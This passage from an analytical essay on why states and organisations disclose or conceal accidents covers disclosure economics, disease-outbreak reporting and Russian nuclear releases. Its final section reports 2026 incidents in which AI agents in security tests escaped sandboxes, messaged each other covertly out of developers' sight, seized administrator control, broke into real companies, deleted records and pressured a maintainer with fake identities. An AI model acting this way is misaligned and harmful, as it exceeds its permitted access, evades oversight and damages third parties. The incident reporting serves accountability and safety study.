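So far we have assumed that silence harms a state only if somebody finds evidence of the accident. But an audience can also draw conclusions from the silence, and in 1981 two economists showed that such inferences can make secrets impossible to keep.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller can be vague or say nothing but cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing from vagueness and might as well give the true number.

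Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts about a product to report. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", assuming that any fact he withholds is very unfavourable, so he does best to disclose everything. Economists call this process unravelling.

Suppose four governments run the same type of reactor, and each has inspected its own for faults. The public knows that the results are 0, 1, 2 and 3, where 3 is the most dangerous, but not which government has which. If all four keep quiet, people assume each reactor scores the average, 1.5. The government with the 0 therefore publishes its result to show that its reactor is safer than that. The average for the remaining three is now 2, so the government with the 1 publishes too. That raises the average to 2.5, and the government with the 2 follows. Everyone then knows that the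 last government has the 3, even though it hasn't published its result.

The argument depends on strong assumptions. Grossman ruled out lies because his buyers could check every statement after the sale. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on tainted meat, and outsiders could not check this properly for 13 years. Milgrom pointed out that buyers in his own model could even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and suggested that a more realistic model would drop this assumption.

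### When there may be nothing to report

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers keep quiet about information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the earnings. The answer that became influential, as Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) summarise it in *Random Disclosure Costs*, is that a manager who has no news cannot prove it, so one with bad news can pretend to have none.

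Suppose that in Grossman's apple example half the sellers have never counted their apples, and that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Buyers can no longer assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because many unlabelled boxes belong to sellers who have not counted, and those boxes hold 50 apples on average. A seller who has counted will therefore label the box only if it holds more apples than buyers expect to find in an unlabelled one.

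An equation from Bertomeu and colleagues gives the cut-off t, the number of apples below which sellers keep quiet. If u is the share of sellers who have not counted their apples, t satisfies u(50 − t) = (1 − u)t²/200. When half the sellers have not counted, t is about 41. Even when only a tenth have not counted, t is about 24. Full unravelling happens only when u is zero and labelling is free. If a label costs as much as 10 apples, sellers with fewer than 20 keep quiet even when every seller has counted.

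Accidents can be even easier to hide. Imagine 100 governments that run dangerous plants, ten of which have had an accident this year. The other 90 have nothing to report and no way to prove it. If all 100 keep quiet, the public thinks there is a one in ten chance that any given government is hiding an accident. If a known accident does a government 10 units of harm, this suspicion does about 1, so the ten are better off keeping quiet. Unravelling never starts because the 90 accident-free governments cannot set themselves apart.

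A state has a practical reason for blanket secrecy. The Soviet government normally published nothing about Mayak, so its silence after the explosion revealed nothing. A government that regularly reports minor mishaps gives up some of this protection, because people would notice if the reports stopped.

An admission by one state can also make it harder for others to stay silent. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how Citibank reported the level of default on its loans to developing countries, after which other banks made similar announcements. Investors presumably guessed that the other banks had bad loans too. Similarly, if one country admits a fault in its reactors, people will ask every other country with the same design what it has found.

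### What disease outbreaks show

Governments face the choice of whether to report a disease outbreak far more often than a nuclear accident, so there is more evidence about how they decide. The comparison is imperfect because an outbreak is usually nobody's fault, and a government that reports one has more reason to fear lost trade than blame.

Disclosure can cost a state a lot in lost trade and tourism. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. Peru's health minister said that "nothing compares to the loss of markets". *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) puts the loss in food sales and tourism at $790 million, far more than the disease cost the country in health and productivity.

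In one model, a country that detects an outbreak can report it to the World Health Organization, which may send medical help, but trading partners may then impose sanctions. The country reports if it values the lives that help would save at home more than the trade it would lose. Suppose an epidemic would kill 10,000 people at home and foreign help would cut its probability from 30 to 10 per cent. Help would then save 2,000 lives on average, and the country would weigh those lives against the lost trade. The country's decision would be the same if the epidemic would also kill 50,000 people abroad, because it counts only deaths at home.

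The trading partners choose sanctions to protect their own people and similarly ignore deaths in the reporting country. They also cannot credibly promise to be lenient, because once a report arrives, it is in their interest to restrict trade.

A government that does not intend to report an outbreak has less reason to look for one. If it does not find the outbreak, it has nothing to conceal, but the result for everyone else may be just as bad as if it had concealed one.

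Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, found that countries have more reason to report an outbreak if their partners already restrict trade because they suspect an undetected one. In the earlier calculation, if a silent state loses 4 from suspicion alone, hiding is the better choice only when the chance of discovery is below one fifth, instead of one third. Better tests can discourage reporting. They make a positive result more convincing, so partners impose heavier sanctions on a country that reports one and worry less about a country that reports nothing.

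*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines how incentives affected meningitis reporting in 54 African countries. After an outbreak at the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to have a vaccine that cost $55, more than many could afford. Governments may have feared that reporting cases would draw attention to their pilgrims. From 1996, an international group supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic, which gave governments a reason to report.

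Reporting changed as the theory predicts. Under the Saudi rules, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by about 5 percentage points a year compared with the earlier trend. After the vaccine scheme began, it rose by about 6 points a year. Measles reports, which neither policy affected, showed no clear change. With measles as a comparison, the fall in meningitis reporting shrank to 3.4 points a year and became statistically weak, while the rise remained clear.

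The fall was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a history of large outbreaks. Dye's argument would suggest this pattern, since a country that seldom had meningitis could stop reporting cases without arousing suspicion, but nobody would have believed a sudden absence of cases in the belt. The vaccine scheme also introduced a standard way of reporting, which may account for part of the rise. Laxminarayan and colleagues warn that a study of this kind cannot prove causation.

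The 2003 SARS epidemic shows the harm of reporting late. In November 2002, health authorities in Guangdong province told the ministry in Beijing about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases. China did not inform the WHO until early February and kept the organisation's teams out of Guangdong until early April. In late February, a doctor from the province spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people, some of whom carried the disease to other countries. More than 800 people had died by June, according to Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*.

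In their 2007 paper, Malani and Laxminarayan write that earlier reporting could have saved many hundreds of lives. That is a strong claim, since it would mean most of the people who died, and the WHO already knew about the outbreak when the doctor travelled. But China also withheld its scientists' February finding that linked the disease to a new coronavirus, which the WHO's scientists could not establish for themselves until mid-April. The dates do not show why officials waited. If they were betting that the outbreak would die out before anyone abroad noticed, the odds were poor because the disease was infectious.

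South African scientists promptly told the WHO about a new variant of the Covid virus, later named Omicron, on 24 November 2021. The next day Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed restrictions too. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that this punished the country for being good at detecting variants. Dutch officials later found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before the bans began.

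South Africa reported Omicron even though other countries had already banned its travellers over an earlier variant, so the threat of a ban does not always stop a government from reporting. South Africa would also have gained little by hiding Omicron, since scientists in Botswana had found the same variant. A country that had found a variant nobody else could yet detect would be more tempted to hide it, and it would have seen how other countries treated South Africa.

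### Should a rival speak up?

The chance of public exposure also depends on whether other governments reveal what they know. Suppose a rival has a 60 per cent chance of detecting a hidden accident and makes half of its discoveries public. The chance of public exposure is then 30 per cent, just below the one-third threshold, so the state does better to hide the accident. If the rival made every discovery public, the chance would be 60 per cent and the state would do better to admit the accident. A state that expects its rival to stay silent therefore has more reason to conceal an accident.

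Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* models a similar choice, in which a well-informed state discovers that another country has secretly broken an international rule and must decide whether to reveal it. Publicity may pressure the offender into stopping. But it can also lead other countries to break the rule, either because they learn that violations are common or because they now feel threatened and want to protect themselves.

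As an invented example, suppose the informed state gains 10 if exposure stops the offender and loses 15 if exposure fails and others break the rule too. If r is the chance of success, the average payoff from exposure is 10r − 15(1 − r), which is positive only when r is above 60 per cent. The informed state should therefore keep quiet about violations it probably cannot reverse. Carnegie and Carson found this pattern in declassified American documents on nuclear weapons. American leaders hid what they knew when they thought a country's progress was irreversible and likely to make others follow, and otherwise shared it.

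Governments don't choose to have accidents, so exposing one won't encourage others the way exposing a violation might. But a rival that knows about an accident still has other effects to weigh before revealing it. Suppose embarrassing its opponent is worth 8 and the risk to its intelligence sources takes away 3. If the rival has no industry using the same technology, it gains 5 by speaking up. If it has one, the news may also do 6 worth of damage to that industry, leaving the rival 1 worse off. That would fit the American government's silence about Kyshtym and its accusation over Sverdlovsk, though the reason for its silence remains a guess.

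A rival may also keep quiet to avoid a crisis. Carson's book *Secret Wars*, which he discussed in E-International Relations' *Austin Carson* (2019), argues that governments conceal other countries' covert military activity to keep wars limited.

Both governments may disregard the people living downwind of the accident when making their decisions. The state that had the accident may not be accountable to those people, and they are not the rival's citizens.

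### One accident, a whole industry

Most people cannot tell one reactor design from another, so an accident at one plant makes them more afraid of all the others. After Chernobyl, Italian voters turned against nuclear power in a referendum and Italy shut down its plants, although none were of the Soviet type. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) also describes how Finland halted its plans for a new reactor and did not start building one until about 2005.

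CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025) reports that statistical analysis associates the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island with a 72 per cent decline in reactor construction worldwide. It also reports that countries were more than 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear power stations after Chernobyl than before.

Other researchers disagree, especially about Three Mile Island. Csereklyei examined 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found that only Chernobyl had a negative effect worldwide, which wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. She also cites a 2012 study by Fuhrmann that found serious effects from both accidents. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found an immediate and lasting slowdown after Chernobyl, mainly in democracies. They write that the number of American plants had kept growing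 quickly despite Three Mile Island. That number could have grown even if the industry was in trouble, because plants already under construction kept opening. The Option Space notes that companies cancelled many planned American reactors between 1980 and 1984, and that regulators approved no new ones until 2012.

It is hard to tell how much of this decline the accidents caused. The number of new reactors started each year had already fallen sharply from 1977, two years before Three Mile Island. Oil prices had jumped in 1973, high interest rates made expensive plants harder to finance, and electricity companies needed fewer big new power stations. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* reports that American construction times also rose, from 40–60 months for plants finished in the 1960s to 150–200 months by the late 1970s. Simply comparing the years before and after 1979 would wrongly attribute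 the effects of all these changes to the accident.

Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* estimates that the panic after Chernobyl led to nearly 400 fewer reactors. The same caution applies here, because the estimate assumes that the earlier growth would have continued.

Competitors also exploited the fear. Makarin and colleagues found that fossil fuel companies gave more to American politicians' campaigns after Chernobyl, and that members of Congress who received this money voted against nuclear power more often. In Britain, MPs sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. An accident may therefore do more damage to an industry that has powerful opponents.

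This shared risk gives operators a reason to watch each other. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected their plants and pressured the worst performers.

A country that depends on nuclear power has more to lose from admitting an accident than one with a single reactor. Suppose the damage to its other plants raises the loss from admitting an accident from 10 to 20, and the loss from being caught hiding it is 30. Hiding is then the better choice until the chance of discovery reaches two thirds. States also have a reason to keep each other's accidents secret.

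Avoiding public fear of nuclear power is a poor reason to hide an accident, even if that fear does great harm, because hiding the accident can also hide its technical lesson. Officials could argue that silence serves the public, since people who fear nuclear power may end up breathing more coal smoke. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the decline in nuclear power after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution. They warn against taking the figure literally, and they could not measure the benefit of having fewer reactors that might melt down.

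## Did the nuclear rules made after Chernobyl get states to report?

Sweden learned of the Chernobyl accident from its own instruments at Forsmark, and other governments wanted a better system for reporting accidents. Working through the IAEA, they adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the accident. It came into force a month later, and Russia is a party to it.

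### What a state has to report

Under Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), the treaty applies to an accident that meets two conditions. The accident must release radioactive material or be likely to, and it must have caused, or be able to cause, a release across a border "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The treaty gives no figure for what counts as significant, so the country that had the accident is the first to judge whether the release is significant.

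If both conditions hold, that country must "forthwith" tell the IAEA, and any country that may be affected, what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the material released, the weather, the radiation readings and the steps it is taking to protect people. The IAEA passes the warning on to other governments, and each party must keep a contact point available at all times.

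These rules would have required Moscow to report Chernobyl within hours. They probably would not have covered Kyshtym, because the contaminated land lay inside the Soviet Union. The treaty also does not require a government to warn its own citizens, who are usually closest to the accident.

Enforcement is weak, and the treaty provides for no inspections or penalties. A state can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year of talks, but any country can opt out of this when it joins.

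The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident does not mention nuclear weapons. Its list of covered facilities includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", fuel and waste plants, and radioactive sources used in industry, medicine and spacecraft. For accidents outside Article 1, Article 3 says only that states "may" give notice. The five recognised nuclear powers said they would report weapons accidents voluntarily. The Resident Representative of China to the IAEA (1986), for example, promised to report other nuclear accidents that might have radiological effects across borders. Because such reporting is voluntary, the government with the most to hide still decides whether to report.

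### A scale for the public and an exchange for operators

In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl is a 7, Kyshtym a 6 and Three Mile Island a 5. The scale helps the public judge how worried to be, but it does not provide immediate warnings or technical lessons. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019) points out that the IAEA does not rate an accident until the country where it happened reports it, so the scale also depends on that country's honesty.

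In 1989 the companies and ministries that ran nuclear power stations founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, modelled on the American institute set up after Three Mile Island. Members inspect each other's plants and exchange reports on failures and near misses. Operators are now supposed to share technical lessons this way, whereas the Convention is mainly for immediate warnings. The reports are confidential, which probably makes operators more willing to admit mistakes but keeps the public from reading them.

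### Ruthenium over Europe

On 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan reported ruthenium-106, a product of nuclear fission, in the air. Within days 27 other European countries had found it, at up to about 150 millibecquerels per cubic metre (one becquerel is one atomic decay per second). According to Physics Today, these were the highest levels of the isotope in Europe since Chernobyl, though still too low to endanger the public. The IAEA asked its members for information. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 36 countries sent measurements, but none admitted to being the source.

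To locate the source, France's radiation safety institute, IRSN, simulated releases from different places, using the actual weather, and looked for the ones that best reproduced the measurements. The best matches were between the Volga and the Urals, according to IRSN's *Detection of Ruthenium-106 in France and in Europe* (2017). A separate Hungarian study, *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*, pointed to the same area.

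IRSN calculated that an accident of this size in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres. Food could have exceeded the legal limits for radioactivity a few tens of kilometres away. The people most likely to need an immediate warning were those in Russia who lived near the source.

Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues later used 1,100 air measurements and 200 of fallout to trace the release to the southern Urals, possibly to Mayak (*Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, 2019). The most useful readings came from Romania, where stations sampled the air several times a day and recorded the plume moving westward. The usual estimate of the release is 250 trillion becquerels (about 6,800 curies), or about one three-hundredth of the radioactivity in the cloud from the Kyshtym explosion.

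Almost no other radioactive material accompanied the ruthenium, which ruled out a burning reactor, and there was far too much ruthenium for a medical source. Some stations also found traces of ruthenium-103, which loses half its radioactivity in 39 days, compared with 372 days for ruthenium-106. The ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 falls about 300-fold each year, and the measured ratio showed that the fuel had left its reactor two years earlier or less. Steinhauser told Physics Today that most plants wait at least four years before reprocessing fuel, because fresher fuel is so radioactive.

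Mayak had a reason to use fresh fuel. It had agreed to make a powerful cerium-144 source for a neutrino experiment in Italy, after a French plant declined the job. Cerium-144 has a half-life of 285 days, so old fuel would not have contained enough. In December 2017 the experiment's leaders told colleagues that "unexpected problems occurred" during purification at Mayak, and two months later the French and Italian partners cancelled the project.

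Hopp, Zok and colleagues narrowed the source down further in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (2020), using an air filter from Vienna. Uranium and plutonium produce different mixtures of ruthenium isotopes when they split. Plutonium builds up in fuel during use, so the mixture shows how long the fuel spent in a reactor. The ruthenium on the filter matched fully used fuel from a VVER, a Russian type of power reactor whose fuel Mayak routinely reprocesses, and not waste from making weapons plutonium. Military secrecy is therefore a much weaker explanation for the silence than it was in 1957.

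### Russia's denials

Rosatom, the state corporation that owns Mayak, said in October 2017 that there had been no incident at any of its facilities. It also said that nobody had found ruthenium in Russia outside St Petersburg, according to TASS. Russia's weather service contradicted the second claim on 20 November, when it published readings from two stations near Mayak. They were 986 and 440 times the previous month's levels, which the service called "extremely high contamination". Rosatom denied an incident again the same day, DW's *Radioactivity source narrowed down* reports.

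The figure of 986 sounds worse than the actual reading, which was 76 millibecquerels per cubic metre, about half the highest level in Bucharest. In a statement published by Rosatom, Mayak reasonably asked, in effect, how its plant could be the source if the highest levels were some 3,000 kilometres away. It added that a leak during reprocessing would have released dozens of other isotopes. But ruthenium can turn into a gas and escape without the others. A narrow plume can also miss the nearest instruments, and a filter that collects air for several days averages out a brief peak.

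Mayak had also said that it had not extracted ruthenium for years. Bellona (2017) reported that in December an adviser to the plant's director conceded that ruthenium routinely appears during fuel reprocessing there, but denied any major leak.

An institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences then convened an international commission, which met in January and April 2018. After the first meeting, IRSN's *Detection in October 2017 of Ruthenium 106 in France and in Europe* (2018) reported agreement that the ruthenium could not have come from a satellite, the explanation Rosatom had favoured. But in 2019 the commission's Russian chairman told Physics Today that there was too little data to rule out a satellite. All the foreign members placed the source in the Mayak region, but the Russian members disagreed. ENSREG, the European regulators' joint group, said in its statement *2017* that regulators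 had asked to take measurements on site but did not get a positive answer.

Russia may not have broken the Convention, even if Mayak was the source. The treaty covers reprocessing plants, but the levels abroad were harmless, so Russia could argue that the release had no safety significance for another state. That argument would have been harder to make on the first day, when the plant's managers could hardly have known where the plume would go. A French official who presented IRSN's findings to the commission thought the accident would probably rate 4 or 5 on the international scale, but it has no rating because no state has reported it.

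Other countries detected the release within days, but Russia seems to have suffered little for its denials beyond bad publicity. It therefore had little reason to admit an accident, even when discovery was nearly certain.

### The explosion at Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion near a missile test site at Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five Rosatom employees. Krzyzaniak (2019) compiled a day-by-day record of what officials said and did:

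| August 2019 | Official statements and actions |
|---|---|
| 8th | The defence ministry reported an explosion in a liquid-fuelled engine, two deaths and normal radiation. The nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation, but its notice disappeared from the internet that evening. |
| 10th | Rosatom announced the five deaths and said the test had involved "isotopic sources". Two radiation monitoring stations stopped sending data. |
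| 13th | The weather service confirmed the rise in radiation. Three more stations stopped sending data. Officials advised villagers to leave for two hours the next day, then withdrew the advice. |
| 20th | A deputy foreign minister said that sharing the stations' data was voluntary. Two stations were sending again. |
| 21st | President Putin said the accident had happened during a test of a promising weapon. |
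| 26th | The weather service named four isotopes it had detected. |

The four isotopes were products of fission, so experts concluded that the accident had involved a reactor. In October an American official said that a nuclear reaction had occurred while the Russians were recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile. *U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion* (Bugos, 2019) reports that the missile had lain on the seabed since a failed test early in 2018. This time a rival government did not stay silent, as President Trump had publicly named the missile four days after the explosion.

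The radiation posed little danger to most residents. Bushuev and Lasica (2019), in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, quote a scientist who compared the peak dose rate favourably with that on a transatlantic flight. The city's notice had been fairly reassuring, so removing it probably frightened people more than leaving it up would have. Pharmacies in two towns reported a run on iodine the next day.

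Hospital staff were at greater risk. Doctors told a newspaper anonymously that nobody had warned them their patients had been exposed to radiation, though an outside expert doubted some details of the report. One doctor later turned out to be contaminated with caesium-137. The hospital could have treated the patients safely if it had been told about the radiation, without knowing what kind of missile had injured them. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) criticised the authorities for withholding safety information even where it clearly had nothing to do with military secrets.

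*Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that when the IAEA asked about the accident, Russia replied that the Convention did not apply because the facility was not "for the peaceful use of nuclear energy". That is a poor reading of the treaty, which covers any reactor "wherever located" and does not limit this to peaceful ones. A better argument, which Russia apparently did not need, was that the accident may not have met the cross-border condition, since the cloud stayed almost entirely over Russian territory, according to a model of the weather after the explosion.

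### Who controls the instruments

The stations that stopped sending data belong to a worldwide network that monitors sound and air for signs of secret nuclear tests. The Vienna-based Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) coordinates the network and pays for the stations in Russia, but Bushuev and Lasica report that the Russian defence ministry runs them. Five of the seven Russian stations that measure radioactive particles stopped sending data. Officials told the CTBTO that they had "communication and network issues".

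Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, pointed out that the stations most likely to detect the plume were among those that were down. The deputy foreign minister's remark about voluntary data also makes an innocent fault harder to believe, though he had a point about the law, because the test-ban treaty has never come into force. The two stations that came back by 20 August were filling in their missing data, so at least some of the readings were only delayed.

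Russia could interrupt this monitoring because it operated the instruments. In 2017 it had no control over the detectors in Milan or Bucharest.

### Two states that reported quickly

In June 2008 cooling water leaked inside the Krško nuclear power station in Slovenia. The operators shut the reactor down, and the leak did not contaminate the surroundings. Slovenia told the IAEA and the European Union's alert system the same day, though in its hurry the regulator first sent some neighbours the form for a drill. The European Commission warned every member state within hours.

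Slovenia could probably have kept the leak quiet, because foreign instruments had nothing to detect and the leak was too minor for the Convention to require a report. Disclosing it led to alarming headlines around the world but did Slovenia little damage, because the leak was harmless.

Japan had a much worse accident to report in March 2011, when a tsunami cut off cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi power station. It informed the IAEA the same day. Television crews were filming the accident, so Japan could not have hidden it, but the prompt report still helped other governments advise their citizens. The plant's owner, TEPCO, avoided calling the damage a meltdown for two months, and in 2016 its president called this a cover-up. A government that reports an accident immediately may therefore still have to rely on a company that hides how severe it is.

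### What detectors can find out

Instruments in northern Europe recorded 15 small releases between 2014 and 2024 that no authority has officially acknowledged. They were harmless, and most countries would have had no duty to report them. In June 2020, Estonia, Finland and Sweden detected one and promptly published their readings. The IAEA said the source was probably a reactor but could not locate it, according to World Nuclear News' *Source of low-level European release remains unknown*.

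The clearest of these detections came in May 2023, when stations in Finland, Sweden and Estonia picked up 16 artificial isotopes. In *Investigations on the source term of the May 2023 detection event*, Ingremeau and colleagues (2025) tested 420 possible locations and traced the release to an area stretching from Estonia into western Russia. One isotope, scandium-46, forms in the titanium-bearing steel of VVER reactors. They concluded that the material probably came from resin used to clean a reactor's cooling water after some of the reactor's fuel had leaked. But they could not explain how the resin's contents got into the air, and they described their best scenario as speculative and based on "highly unlikely assumptions".

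Scientists learned far more about the 2017 ruthenium release, including the age of the fuel, the type of reactor it came from and the probable plant, but they still do not know what went wrong. Bellona's director suspected the wrong filter on a furnace that turns waste into glass. Steinhauser suggested a fire or an explosion, and said that even a pinhole in a pipe could have let some of the gas out. Each of these causes would call for a different repair at other reprocessing plants, and only the people who were at the plant when it happened could say which repair is needed.

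## How have AI incidents come to light so far?

AI companies also hold most of the evidence about their own accidents. Between July and September 2026, four companies disclosed that their AI models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests, and a British government institute reported similar problems in its own testing.

In these tests, a developer gives a model a hacking exercise to find out how dangerous the model could be. The model works as an agent, carrying out a long series of actions by itself. Testers switch off some of the safeguards that stop customers from using the model for hacking. The main protection is then usually the sandbox, a set of computers cut off from everything outside the exercise.

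### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems in July 2026 and announced it on the 16th. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent system had run the whole attack and had reached some internal data and login credentials. The company reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It did not know whose model the system used.

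The models belonged to OpenAI, which did not know either. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. A technical report that OpenAI published later describes what followed. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's research systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July, ten days after its agents first got into Hugging Face's servers and two days after the alert.

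OpenAI (2026) called the findings in this first statement preliminary. A week later it added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that security researchers and executives were pressing the company to publish more.

The first statement also left out how the agents had worked together. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they were exchanging messages through a shared store of software packages. OpenAI's staff disabled 311 folders used for these messages in the early hours of 20 July, so the company probably knew about them before it issued the statement. Its researchers described the messaging publicly on 5 August. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that, according to the researchers, the agents had communicated this way before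 the break-in without the company's knowledge.

### Earlier warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, contradicts that. In late May an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were exchanging messages in this way and probing the network. The staff on call said there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents crashed the software store by overloading it, and investigators then found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about, told the software's maker about one of them and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again.

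OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July crash had not known about the message board or understood its significance. Similarly, the people who understood the danger of the RBMK's control rods were not the ones running the reactor. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the staff who saw the early signs were hiding them. But stopping the tests in June might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

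OpenAI let outsiders check part of its account. Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR also corrected OpenAI's July explanation that the agents were after the answers to the test, finding that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grading worked. This matters to other developers because hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

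OpenAI limited METR's inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself. The inquiry also excluded the company's own investigation process. METR therefore could not judge whether OpenAI had handled the warnings carelessly. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR wrote that it had pointed out every cut that was important to its conclusions.

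METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had affected some of its editing decisions, but it stood by its findings. Few investigators are so open about this pressure, but anyone who needs a company's permission to investigate it probably feels some.

### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own test records. It started on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs, notified the three affected organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

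The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. In the most serious case, a model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data.

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. By then, a victim of one of the April attacks had lost about three months in which it could have changed its passwords and checked what the intruder had taken.

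On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR, which had agreed to investigate. They then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (a model behaving in ways its developers did not want). In September it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and disregarded evidence that their targets were real. In its new summary of the most serious case, it also reported that the model had deleted records, which it had not mentioned in July.

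Anthropic said its July explanation was overconfident because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. This is plausible, since it published within a week of finding them. But the July explanation also made its models look better than the corrected one did, and Anthropic had used it to contrast its incidents with OpenAI's. A company in a hurry may be more inclined to accept an explanation that suits it. Anthropic did correct the explanation itself, less than six weeks later.

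### A government institute reports on itself

On 28 July of the same year, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They shut down the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in 10 of 122 test runs had taken actions against real people and organisations. The most serious action was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to pressure one of its maintainers, who refused the code. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted, and an OpenAI model took the other two.

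AISI warned GitHub, the website that hosted the project, and published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it acknowledged that it had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models became more capable.

This is the only case here in which part of a government disclosed its own accident, and the disclosure was prompt. But AISI exists to find dangerous behaviour in AI models, so an alarming result helps justify its work. The ministry that ran Mayak could not have expected any such benefit from admitting that a waste tank had exploded.

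### Two companies confirm press reports

Meta and Google confirmed their incidents after journalists had reported them. The technology news site The Information broke the Meta story under the headline *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta probably confirmed the incident on 5 August, since Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported the confirmation that day, although Osmonbekov dates it to Thursday 6 August. Meta blamed a configuration error and promised a full retrospective once it had the facts. The news came at an awkward time, just after Meta had launched its first AI coding agent.

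Google's case took longer to emerge. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, in one case by guessing passwords, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a list of such incidents, noted that Google confirmed this on 18 September. Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google said it had informed the companies and revised its testing procedures, according to Free Press Journal's *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test*.

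The four-month gap does not show that Google kept quiet for that long. Irregular, which was involved in the Meta and Google tests as well as Anthropic's, began its own investigation in July and may have found these incidents only then. When Google learned of the break-ins matters more for judging its conduct than when they happened.

### A paragraph in a technical paper

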